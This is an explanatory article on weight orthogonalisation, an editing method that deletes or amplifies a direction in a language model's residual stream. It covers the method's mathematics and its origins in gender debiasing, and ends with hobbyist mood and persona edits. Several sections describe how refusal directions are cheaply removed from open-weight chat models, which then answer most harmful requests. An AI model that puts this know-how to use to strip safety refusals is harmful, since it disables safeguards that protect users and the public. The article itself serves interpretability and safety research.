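# Weight orthogonalisation as a general method for steering language model behaviour

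## What weight orthogonalisation is and where it came from

Weight orthogonalisation is a method of changing how a language model behaves by editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone using it picks a direction in the model's internal state that seems to correspond to one behaviour, then edits the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer produce anything along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to stop chat models from refusing requests, and the method is still best known for that. Others have since tried variants of it on tone, personality, answer length and reasoning.

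### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

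Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it at the centre of their account of how transformers work. At any depth it is a plain sum:

residual stream = token's starting vector + outputs of all the layers so far

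The stream is the channel through which every layer affects the later ones, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers say that layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it.

The attention part and the MLP each multiply their result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream, and an embedding matrix supplies the stream's starting vector. These are the write matrices. Apart from constant terms in some models, everything in the stream has come through one of them. Weight orthogonalisation depends on this, because it means that editing all the write matrices can control what the stream can contain.

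Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 512th number in the vector to mean anything by itself. If the stream holds recognisable concepts, they are more likely to lie along directions that mix many of the numbers.

Developers turn a model that has only learned to predict text into a chat model through instruction tuning. They train it further on examples of requests with good replies, and often on people's judgements of which reply is better. The same stage usually teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Outsiders can apply weight orthogonalisation only to models with open weights, because a user who reaches a model through a website cannot change its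 weight matrices.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates chat models and comes from word vectors, or word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013 researchers noticed that simple arithmetic on these vectors tracked meaning. The step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if a single direction represented gender.

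The general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their activations (the vectors they compute while running). A direction here is a unit vector, meaning a vector of length one, and how far an activation extends along it (its component in that direction) measures how strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a technique, without testing it.

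The evidence that models represent features linearly is good but patchy. Lee and colleagues list linear evidence for features including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and sycophancy. They also describe results that depended on the details of the test. One popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly (62–75%) at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but reached 99% at predicting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move. The model did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms researchers had first tried.

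Some features do not fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that the days of the week lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. When they gave the model Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the vector shifted towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for such in-between positions in ordinary text and did not find them. The surrounding words mostly moved all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift left seven separate clusters. A ring or a set of spokes takes at least two dimensions, so deleting one direction would flatten the shape without removing it.

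These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to dispute but not much help in a particular case. Lee and colleagues conclude that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or to later models. Anyone who wants to edit a behaviour through a direction therefore has to check that the model represents that behaviour as a direction.

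### Estimating a direction

The usual way to find a candidate is the difference of means. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for gloom. They put a few dozen everyday questions to a chat model, about picnics and houseplants and train journeys, and record the residual stream as it answers. Then they ask the same questions again with a request for gloomy answers. They average the recorded vectors in each condition and subtract:

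d = (average with the gloomy request) − (average without it)

Picnics and houseplants appear equally in both averages, so they cancel out, as does everything else the two conditions share. Only consistent differences between the conditions remain in d. If the gloomy answers also happen to be shorter, d will partly reflect brevity too. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector.

*Persona Matters* (2026) used this recipe for seven traits relevant to education. For each trait, the researchers wrote one standing instruction encouraging it and another eliciting its opposite, then had the model answer the same 20 questions under both. This contrast differs slightly from the one above. The experimenter chooses which to use, and gloomy minus cheerful may not give the same direction as gloomy minus neutral.

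Subtracting two averages is simpler than training a classifier, and it has held up well in comparison. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared methods of finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Difference of means classified statements about as accurately as the alternatives, and its directions had more influence on the model's output, which is what matters for an edit. They argue that this is because a standard classifier is trained to find the best dividing line and will tilt its direction to avoid interference from unrelated features, whereas the difference of means points from one group to the other.

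The same paper gives an example of a direction that captures the wrong thing. In one mid-sized model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. A direction taken from either set alone would have seemed to represent truth but failed on the other set. In a larger model from the same family, both sets separated along a similar direction.

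The method's success also has a mathematical explanation, which Nora Belrose set out in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. A linear classifier scores a vector by a weighted sum of its numbers. If the two groups have the same average vector, the classifier's average score is the same for both, and under the usual ways of measuring error it can do no better than a constant guess. Removing the component along one direction, the difference of means, makes the averages equal. This erases all the information about a two-way concept that a linear classifier could use, and no edit that leaves the averages different can do so. Belrose also proved that when the exact direction the model relies on is unknown, adding the difference of means has the best worst case.

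The guarantee covers only linear information in the activations used to compute the averages. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they may pick up traces that a linear classifier would miss.

### From gender in word vectors to refusal in chat models

People were removing directions from word vectors well before anyone did this to a chat model. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) credits the first such algorithm for word vectors to Ben Schmidt, who works in the digital humanities. In *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) wanted to see what the language of university teacher reviews would look like without gender. He trained word vectors on some 14 million reviews and removed each vector's component along "he" minus "she", then its component along "man" minus "woman". The word "guy" was the 1,826th closest to "she" in the original vectors and about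 the sixth closest afterwards.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues used the operation to reduce gender bias in word vectors. They combined ten pairs such as she/he and daughter/son into a single gender direction and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she/he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), Dev and Phillips simplified the procedure by projecting the direction out of *all* words, arguing that going from 300 dimensions to 299 should do very little harm. Weight orthogonalisation relies on much the same assumption, but for vectors with many more dimensions.

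In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that gender information survived Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit. They took the 1,000 words that had been most gender-biased before the edit and used a clustering algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original male/female split with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". This does not contradict Belrose's later theorem, because the deleted direction came from ten pairs of explicitly gendered words and was not the difference between the average vectors of the male- and female-biased words being tested. The operation removes only what lies along the chosen direction, so anything correlated with the concept that lies elsewhere survives.

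In a language model, the vector for a word changes with its context and from layer to layer, so there is no fixed table of vectors to edit. By 2020 researchers were applying the same projection to these contextual vectors. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues gave an exact formula for erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Other groups had meanwhile found that they could steer a model's output by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs, a method called activation addition.

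Arditi and colleagues combined these lines of work. They announced the result on 27 April 2024 in a post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. They released the full paper in June and published it later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. These models are all old now, and the result is best treated as a historical finding.

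For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. When they removed this direction from the residual stream as the model ran, an operation they named directional ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, models began to refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous. The two tests together, but neither alone, support the claim that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

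This work introduced weight orthogonalisation as a way to make the removal permanent. The method edits the write matrices so that they have no output along the direction. This is mathematically equivalent to directional ablation, and it leaves an ordinary model file that runs with no extra code. The edited models kept most of their abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. On TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, all five of these models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of request that models refuse.

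The effect on refusal also varied between models. On a separate benchmark, with each model's default system prompt, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of requests, while the edited Llama 2 models did so for only 4–23%. Without the system prompt, the Llama 2 figures rose to 61–80%, so those models' refusals did not depend only on the deleted direction.

Arditi and colleagues call their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and they concede that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the adding and removing experiments test different mathematical objects. The adding experiment used the vector at its full length, so its size mattered, while the removing experiment used only the line along which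 the vector points. Both worked, but treating them as evidence for a single thing requires a further assumption. This matters more for behaviours other than refusal, because a direction that works when added may do little when removed.

### Is refusal a special case?

The same edit can be applied to any direction, not only the one for refusal, and a direction can be computed as a difference of means for any contrast that somebody can write prompts for. If many behaviours have their own directions, then weight orthogonalisation is a general tool. It is also cheap, as Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

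But refusal may be an unusually easy target. It is close to a yes-or-no decision, and models often express it in stock phrases. Gloom varies in degree and affects a whole answer, and a habit of reasoning may depend on many steps. Chat models also already refuse, so an edit can work by removing a direction. Making a model gloomy when it is cheerful by default requires enlarging or adding one. Later evidence that even refusal involves more than one direction complicates the comparison.

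Refusal may be a special case, or the same kind of edit may be able to control a model's behaviour in general. Finding out requires tests on other behaviours that also measure what changes besides the target.

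## What the algebra allows: removing, amplifying and adding a direction

The algebra limits what any weight edit can do, but experiments are needed to show whether the edit changes behaviour as intended. For example, reversing the sign of weight orthogonalisation amplifies whatever the model already writes along the direction, which is different from adding the trait.

### Removing a direction

Take a direction r and a vector x from the residual stream. The component of x along r, written rᵀx, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and x = (5, 0), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. So x contains three copies of r, or (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting them leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose component along r is zero. This is directional ablation:

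x' = x − r rᵀx

Arditi and colleagues did this at every token position, after every attention part and every MLP. The same subtraction can be made once, in the weights. Let W be a write matrix and t the vector that it multiplies, so that Wt is what the layer adds to the stream. Weight orthogonalisation replaces W with

W' = W − r rᵀW

For any t, the new output is W't = Wt − r rᵀ(Wt), which is the old output with its component along r removed.

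It takes one more step to show that editing each layer's contribution is the same as ablating the whole running total. Suppose the stream holds x and the layer adds Wt. Ablating the sum gives

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + W't

If x has no component along r, the first bracket equals x and the result is x + W't, which is what the edited model computes. Editing the embedding matrix ensures that the stream starts with no component along r, so the first layer receives the same vector under either method, computes the same t and adds the same output. The same then holds for each later layer in turn.

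The argument fails if any matrix or bias that writes to the stream is left unedited. Besides the token embedding and the layers' output matrices, some older models have a matrix of position embeddings, and some models have output biases, which are constant vectors that a layer adds after the multiplication. A bias b needs the same edit, b' = b − r rᵀb. If one matrix keeps its original values, whatever it writes along r stays in the stream, because the edited layers no longer write along r and so cannot cancel it.

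The proof also assumes that the write matrix's output is added to the stream unchanged. Google's Gemma 2 models normalise a layer's output and multiply each number in the vector by its own learned factor before adding it to the stream. Those factors can reintroduce a small component along r.

### Why the change is rank-one

A write matrix with three inputs and a two-number output shows what the edit does to individual weights. Let its columns be (5, 0), (4, −3) and (1, −2), so that each column is the output when one input is 1 and the others are 0. The row vector rᵀW is then (3, 0, −1), which lists how much each input contributes along r. The edit subtracts the column r times this row:

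r rᵀW = (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ × (3, 0, −1)

The edit changes the weight matrix by one column times one row, so it is a rank-one update. It can alter every weight, but each column of the change must be a multiple of the same column. In Llama 3 8B, an MLP output matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 58.7 million weights. The column and row that determine its update have 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 entries in total.

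Other rank-one updates have the same form, W' = W + u vᵀ. For an input t, the update adds u multiplied by the number vᵀt, so u determines the line along which it pushes the stream and v determines how hard it pushes. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes such an update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. In weight orthogonalisation, u and v both come from r, so the update reads the component along r and writes along r.

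### Partial removal and amplification

Multiplying the update by a strength a, and allowing either sign, gives a family of edits:

W' = W ± a r rᵀW

If a layer used to write a component c along r, it now writes (1 ± a)c. Everything perpendicular to r stays the same. With the minus sign, a = 1 removes the component, a = 0.5 halves it, and values above 1 reverse its sign. With the plus sign, the component grows. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses both signs, to suppress refusals and to shorten answers. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the plus sign to induce styles. Xu and Sheng call this orthogonalisation too, although an amplified matrix is not orthogonal to r.

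The three columns of the small matrix respond to the edit quite differently:

| Original output | Component along r | Output after removal | Output after amplification, a = 1.2 | Amplified component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) | (7.16, 2.88) | 6.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | (0.28, −2.96) | −2.2 |

If r is a direction for gloom, amplification makes the first output much gloomier. It leaves the second unchanged whatever the value of a, because that output has no component along r. It pushes the third further away from gloom.

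Amplification scales the existing component along a direction, so it cannot create one where there is none, as Glass and colleagues also point out. A component of exactly zero is rare in a vector with thousands of numbers, so in practice amplification nearly always changes something. But it enlarges the component regardless of why it is there. For example, if a layer writes a little along the gloom direction whenever a text mentions rain, amplification will enlarge that too.

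The formula is also the same for r and −r, because the two minus signs cancel in r rᵀ. Amplifying "gloomy average minus cheerful average" is therefore the same edit as amplifying "cheerful average minus gloomy average". Which way an answer moves depends on the sign of the component that the model writes along the direction.

A related rule operates on activations while the model runs. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) adds λ times the component already present, on the grounds that bias varies between inputs and a uniform correction would be too large for some and too small for others. Setting λ = −1 removes however much bias is present on each input. Scaling suits bias removal because an unbiased input needs no correction. It is much less suitable for making every answer gloomy, because it adds little where the component is small.

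### Zero is not neutral

These formulas measure the component from zero, but a component of zero does not necessarily mean that the behaviour is absent. A direction found by difference of means depends only on the difference between two averages, not on where either average lies.

Suppose the average component along r is 5 for gloomy answers and 2 for ordinary ones. Amplification with a = 1.2 takes these averages to 11 and 4.4, so ordinary answers move towards gloom. Suppose instead that the averages are −1 and −4. The difference is still 3 and the direction is the same, but the same amplification takes the averages to −2.2 and −8.8. The gap widens, but both averages move away from gloom. Full *removal* would make ordinary answers gloomier here, because it would raise their average from −4 to 0, past the original gloomy average of −1. A researcher therefore has to measure the component in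 the unedited model before choosing a sign.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this problem their starting point. A linear function has no constant term, whereas an affine function may have one. They argue that the degree of a behaviour is an affine function of the activation, because the usual level of most behaviours is not "none" and typical activations are often far from the zero vector. Let m₀ be the average activation without the behaviour, m₁ the average with it, and d = m₁ − m₀, with r the unit vector along d. Their edit, affine concept editing, is

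x' = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀm₀ + αd

The first subtraction removes the existing component. The next term replaces it with the average for answers that lack the behaviour, and the last moves it towards the average for answers that show it, by a distance set by α. Wherever the input started, α = 0 gives the typical level without the behaviour and α = 1 gives the typical level with it. Directional ablation and activation addition each use only some of these terms.

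Omitting the term for the average can make a model's output incoherent. When Marshall and colleagues applied directional ablation to a recurrent language model, which processes text through a running state instead of a transformer's attention, it produced nonsense. Restoring the term made its text coherent, but control was still imperfect. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests came closest together when α was set to −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the intended range.

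*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a similar distinction for deletion experiments in general: setting a quantity to zero and setting it to its average are different doses, which may move the model by different amounts. Amplification can start from the average too. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) subtracts the mean before scaling a set of neurons, so that positive strengths enlarge departures from typical behaviour. With a single direction and mean m, that rule is

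x' = x + a r rᵀ(x − m) = (x + a r rᵀx) − a r rᵀm

The part in brackets is ordinary amplification. The last term is the same for every input, and a write matrix alone cannot supply it.

### Adding a constant

Activation addition puts the same vector s into the stream for every input:

x' = x + s

No change to W can make it add a fixed, non-zero vector s to its output for every input. Doubling a matrix's input doubles its output, and a zero input gives a zero output, but s has to stay the same.

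Changing a layer's bias can add a constant vector to its output. If the layer computes Wt + b, changing b to b + s adds s for every input t. Glass and colleagues write that activation addition cannot be absorbed into weights, while Arditi and colleagues subtract a refusal vector by changing an MLP bias. Both are right if "weights" in the first case means only the matrices. Many current open models, including the Llama family, have no output biases, so adding a permanent constant would require adding a bias and making sure that the software running the model supports it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that a trained steering vector resembles BitFit, an older fine-tuning method that trains only biases.

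A bias could also complete the affine edit described above. Orthogonalising every write matrix against r makes the stream's component along r zero everywhere. A single bias added at one layer then sets that component to a chosen value, and it keeps that value in all later layers because none of them writes along r. Unlike amplification, this gives every token the same component along r.

Adding or subtracting a constant vector also moves inputs that needed no change. Arditi and colleagues found that directional ablation and subtracting the refusal vector each cut Llama 3 8B's refusal score on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01. But on the model's own answers to harmless instructions, the average error in predicting the next token rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. This is probably because harmless requests already have a low component along the refusal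 direction, so ablation hardly moves them, while subtraction pushes them to values that the model does not normally encounter.

The size of a constant is also hard to choose. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the length of residual-stream vectors varies so much with depth and between model families that a fixed strength could be negligible in some places and overwhelming in others. Its method therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current vector's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes fixed addition as uncalibrated, because every token receives the same vector however much of the trait it already shows. In amplification, the strength a has no units, so a = 1.2 multiplies a layer's component along the direction by 2.2 in any model.

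A constant added to the stream can still affect different prompts very differently. Meral and colleagues studied image and video generators trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. They froze the model from before this training and added fixed vectors to its layers, the same for every prompt. In six image models, these vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, including gains in drawing the words each prompt asked for. The vectors contained no information about those words, so the frozen model must have supplied it when later layers combined the vectors with the prompt.

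However, their vectors came from training. Average differences in activations, the approach closest to difference of means, recovered only 12–79% of the gains in those six models. For text rendering, nearly all the benefit came from the component perpendicular to the average difference. These were not language models, but the result suggests that a better direction may exist even when a difference of means works poorly.

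### The mean-row rule

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed a rank-one edit that looks like a way to add a constant without a bias. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and they changed each write matrix to

W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is a unit vector along the safety direction, α is a strength, and w̄ is the mean of the rows of W. The update always pushes along the line of s, by α times w̄ᵀt. The stated aim is "a small, consistent push" towards refusal, on the reasoning that an average input will receive a component proportional to s.

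Averaging the rows of W and then multiplying by t gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging the numbers in the output. So w̄ᵀt is simply the average of all the numbers in the layer's original output:

w̄ᵀt = average of the entries of Wt

In the small matrix above, the rows are (5, 4, 1) and (0, −3, −2), and their mean is (2.5, 0.5, −0.5). With r as the safety direction and α = 1.2, this rule pushes the output (5, 0) by 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 along r. The output (4, −3) has no component along r, so amplification would leave it unchanged, but this rule pushes it by 0.6. The push on the output (1, −2) is −0.6, which is away from safety. Reversing the sign of any input also reverses the sign of its push, so a positive α does not guarantee a push towards safety.

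Splitting the input into its average t̄ and its departure from that average shows when the rule would behave as intended:

push = α w̄ᵀt̄ + α w̄ᵀ(t − t̄)

The first term is constant. If it is positive and much larger than the second, the edit acts roughly like activation addition. If it is negative, the edit pushes opposite to the intended direction on average. If it is small, the push varies from token to token with little connection to safety. The balance between the two terms can differ from layer to layer and has to be measured. The edits did raise refusal rates in the models tested, by amounts covered later, but the formula alone does not explain why.

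Averaging the numbers in a vector is also somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the whole residual stream would generally change the average but not the model's behaviour. The mean-row rule could therefore push two models differently even if they behaved identically. Amplification would have the same effect after the rotation, because it would rotate with the residual stream.

An input-dependent update can still act much like a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRA adapters, small trained matrices added to a frozen model. The researchers recorded the vectors that an adapter added on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In almost every case, the 40 vectors lay close to a single line. This supports the idea of a common direction, but the measure ignored sign, so some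 vectors may have pointed the opposite way along that line.

### Editing many layers

When every write matrix is edited with strength a, each edit scales only what its own matrix writes, so the stream's component is not multiplied by (1 + a) again at each layer. If every layer still received its original input, the total component would be (1 + a) times the original total, regardless of the number of layers.

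Edits compound because later layers receive inputs that earlier edits have already changed. Suppose the starting vector has a component of 1 along r, and each of 20 later writes adds 10% of the current component. In the unedited model, the component grows to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Amplification with a = 1.2 raises the starting component to 2.2 and each write from 10% to 22%. The final component is then 2.2 × 1.22²⁰, or about 117, which is 17 times the unedited value, compared with the 2.2 times given by the formula for a single layer.

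Amplification can shrink the component if later writes oppose it. Suppose each later write subtracts 10% of the current component. Without amplification, the component falls to about 0.12. Amplification also strengthens the opposing writes, so the component falls to about 0.015, an eighth of its value without the edit.

Real layers are not this simple, but the example shows why the best strength is hard to predict. Xu and Sheng searched values of α, their name for a, from 0.5 to 1.9. The best values fell between 1.1 and 1.4, and higher ones made answers less coherent. When Glass and colleagues tried to shorten answers, a uniform strength of 1 already produced degenerate text. They switched to strengths that peaked at one depth and tapered off on either side, with separate settings for attention and MLP matrices. The two groups used different traits and different ways of choosing a direction,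 and the algebra does not require the same strength to suit both.

Removing a direction twice has the same effect as removing it once. Removal from the weights therefore has an exact equivalent on running activations, which amplification lacks. Glass and colleagues match their amplified weights to the rule h' = h + a r rᵀh, and the match is exact when h is the output of one write matrix. Applying the rule to the whole stream after each of 20 writes, with a = 1.2, would multiply an existing component by 2.2 each time, or by about seven million in total. Partial removal has the same mismatch. Halving each write's contribution along the direction leaves half of the total if the inputs stay the same, but halving the whole stream's component 20 times leaves about a millionth of what was present at the start.

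Activation addition at a single layer avoids repeated scaling, but it still changes what later layers compute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect into the added vector, which stays in the residual stream through to the output, and a remainder containing all the addition's other effects.

### What normalisation does to the edit

Most current models rescale the stream vector to a standard length before each attention part and MLP. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies each number by a learned factor. If we ignore those factors, the layer responds only to the vector's direction, not its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) therefore treats both removal and addition as rotations. Removal always turns the vector to 90 degrees from r, while addition turns it towards r by an amount that depends on the strength.

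Normalisation weakens amplification. The vector (5, 0) has length 5, so its component of 3 along r is 0.6 of its length. Amplification with a = 1.2 raises the component to 6.6 and the length to about 7.7, so the share rises to about 0.86. The component has grown by a factor of 2.2, but the share that the next layer receives has grown only by a factor of 1.4, and it can never exceed 1. The part perpendicular to r, which the edit did not change, has fallen from 0.8 of the length to about 0.52. Strong amplification can therefore damage abilities unrelated to the trait, because it leaves less of the normalised vector for everything else.

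Removal has the opposite effect, and the rest of the vector grows to the standard length. In two dimensions the change is large, with the perpendicular component rising from 0.8 to 1. In a real model, one direction usually makes up little of the vector. If its component is 5% of the vector's length, removing it enlarges everything else by about 0.1%, which helps to explain how a model can lose a direction and keep most of its abilities.

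Rescaling can also hide part of an edit's effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention part, and found that changes in the normalisation factor compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the output, averaged across many layers. Other components can compensate as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed a group of heads from the small model GPT-2 while holding the normalisation at its original values. The heads known to take over still increased their contribution, and the score for detecting them rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. Both experiments removed whole heads instead of a direction, so the figures may not carry over, but an orthogonalised model has the same mechanisms.

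### Combining directions

With activation addition, adding s₁ and then s₂ puts s₁ + s₂ into the residual stream, although later layers may respond to the pair in ways that neither vector would produce alone. Edits that scale a component don't simply add in this way, because r appears twice in their formula.

Xu and Sheng create mixed styles by taking a weighted sum of directions and then editing the weights along the result. Let r₁ stand for pessimism and r₂ for poetic language, and suppose that they are perpendicular. The unit vector halfway between them is u = (r₁ + r₂)/√2, and the matrix in the edit expands to

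u uᵀ = ½ (r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + r₁r₂ᵀ + r₂r₁ᵀ)

The first two terms scale pessimism and poetry separately, at half strength. The last two are cross terms. One changes the pessimism component in proportion to the poetry component, and the other does the reverse.

An output with a component of 2 for pessimism and none for poetry can be written as (2, 0). Amplifying the two directions separately with a = 1.2 changes it to (4.4, 0), while the edit along u changes it to (3.2, 1.2), which adds poetry. The rule that amplification cannot create what is absent still holds, because the original output had a component along u. An output of (2, −2), which is pessimistic and the opposite of poetic, has no component along u, so the edit along u leaves it unchanged, while separate edits give (4.4, −4.4). The two methods agree when the components are equal, as in (2, 2).

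This may be convenient for someone who wants the two styles to appear together, since either will bring in the other, but it is unsuitable for controlling them independently. If the weights in the sum are λ₁ and λ₂ and the sum is not rescaled to length one, the separate terms grow with λ₁² and λ₂² and the cross terms with λ₁λ₂, so doubling both weights quadruples the edit.

Removing the sum of two directions works even worse if the aim is to eliminate both traits. Removing u from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which keeps half of the original pessimism component and adds a negative poetry component. Removing the two directions one after the other works if they are perpendicular, but directions estimated from real prompts often overlap. For example, suppose r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the starting vector is (5, 5). Removing r₁ gives (0, 5). Removing r₂ from that gives (−2.4, 1.8), which again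 has a component along r₁.

The remedy is to replace r₂ with the part of it that is perpendicular to r₁, rescaled to length one, before removing anything. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the unwanted directions, the full edit is

W' = W − Q QᵀW

This removes every direction in the span, and the order no longer matters. The rank of the update equals the number of independent directions. Each one removes a dimension from the space the model can write to, along with anything else the model represents there.

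## First demonstrations on moods and personality traits

In May 2024, about a month after Arditi and colleagues announced their result, a developer known as failspy released MopeyMule on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, edited with the same technique so that it always sounds fed up. The developer had already published models with their refusals removed, and users kept asking whether the technique could also remove a model's cheerfulness, or work in reverse.

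### MopeyMule

failspy took 1,024 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and ran each one through the model twice. The first run had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The second had a system prompt asking for grumpy, irritable answers. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, which failspy then amplified in the weights. This took no training, and the edited model stays in character with no system prompt at all.

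When asked about the moon, MopeyMule answered, "The moon is a big rock that goes around the Earth." When asked how it got there, the model said it didn't know and added, "I'm just a big rock too". It suggested balloons, cake or perhaps a present for a niece's birthday party, then added, "But honestly, what's the point? It's just a birthday party."

Llama 3 8B does not respond like this by default, so the edit clearly changed its behaviour. The system prompt specified irritability, but the answers are closer to listless. The direction may encode brevity and low effort as well as bad temper.

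The answers also became vague and unhelpful. failspy joked about this and warned that the model was only meant to demonstrate the change in behaviour. The vagueness could be part of the character, since a bored speaker would not bother to explain the origin of the moon, or the edit could have made the model worse at recalling or explaining things. Some knowledge evidently survived, because the model recognised a saying about showing up as one often attributed to Woody Allen. To separate the two explanations, someone could give the unedited model the same grumpy system prompt, then test both versions on questions where tone doesn't matter.

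*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for feature steering, a related method that amplifies learned features while a model runs. Steering had a strong effect on emotional and creative styles, but accuracy fell severely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model steered to be "motivational" scored 36.3% on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The paper attributes the loss more to the steering mechanism than to the styles, partly because of how the same models did with ordinary prompts. MopeyMule's edit works differently, but the result is a reason not to attribute all of the model's vagueness to its persona.

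### A prompt in the weights

failspy's own explanation is that the edit effectively puts a "prompt" into the weights. Amplifying the direction makes the model act as if it had received the prompt, and suppressing it makes the model steer away from what the prompt asked for. As an intuition this is useful. The direction did come from a prompt, and the edit does apply to every conversation without taking up any of the text that the model can read at once.

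On 1 July 2024 another Hugging Face user, anakin87, announced a rapping version of the same Llama model and credited failspy with extending the method beyond refusal. The steps listed in *yo-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* are close to MopeyMule's. anakin87 ran 1,024 Alpaca prompts with and without an instruction to act like a rapper, which gave one candidate direction per layer. anakin87 then applied the candidates one at a time, read some of the outputs and kept the direction that worked best. The resulting model introduced itself as "a language model with a lot of fame" and continued in couplets, most of which rhyme.

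anakin87 then tried something harder, a system prompt telling the model to answer correctly while casually persuading the user to visit Italy. The prompt itself worked consistently. The best directions taken from it made the model mention Italy only now and then. One of them made it digress, which anakin87 suggests may be one component of the full behaviour.

Averaging would probably have this effect on such an instruction. The best way to bring up Italy depends on the question, so a recipe request and a tax query would need different changes to the model's activations. Those changes partly cancel in the mean, leaving what they share, such as a tendency to wander off the subject. Rapping and moping suit the method better because they alter nearly every answer in a similar way.

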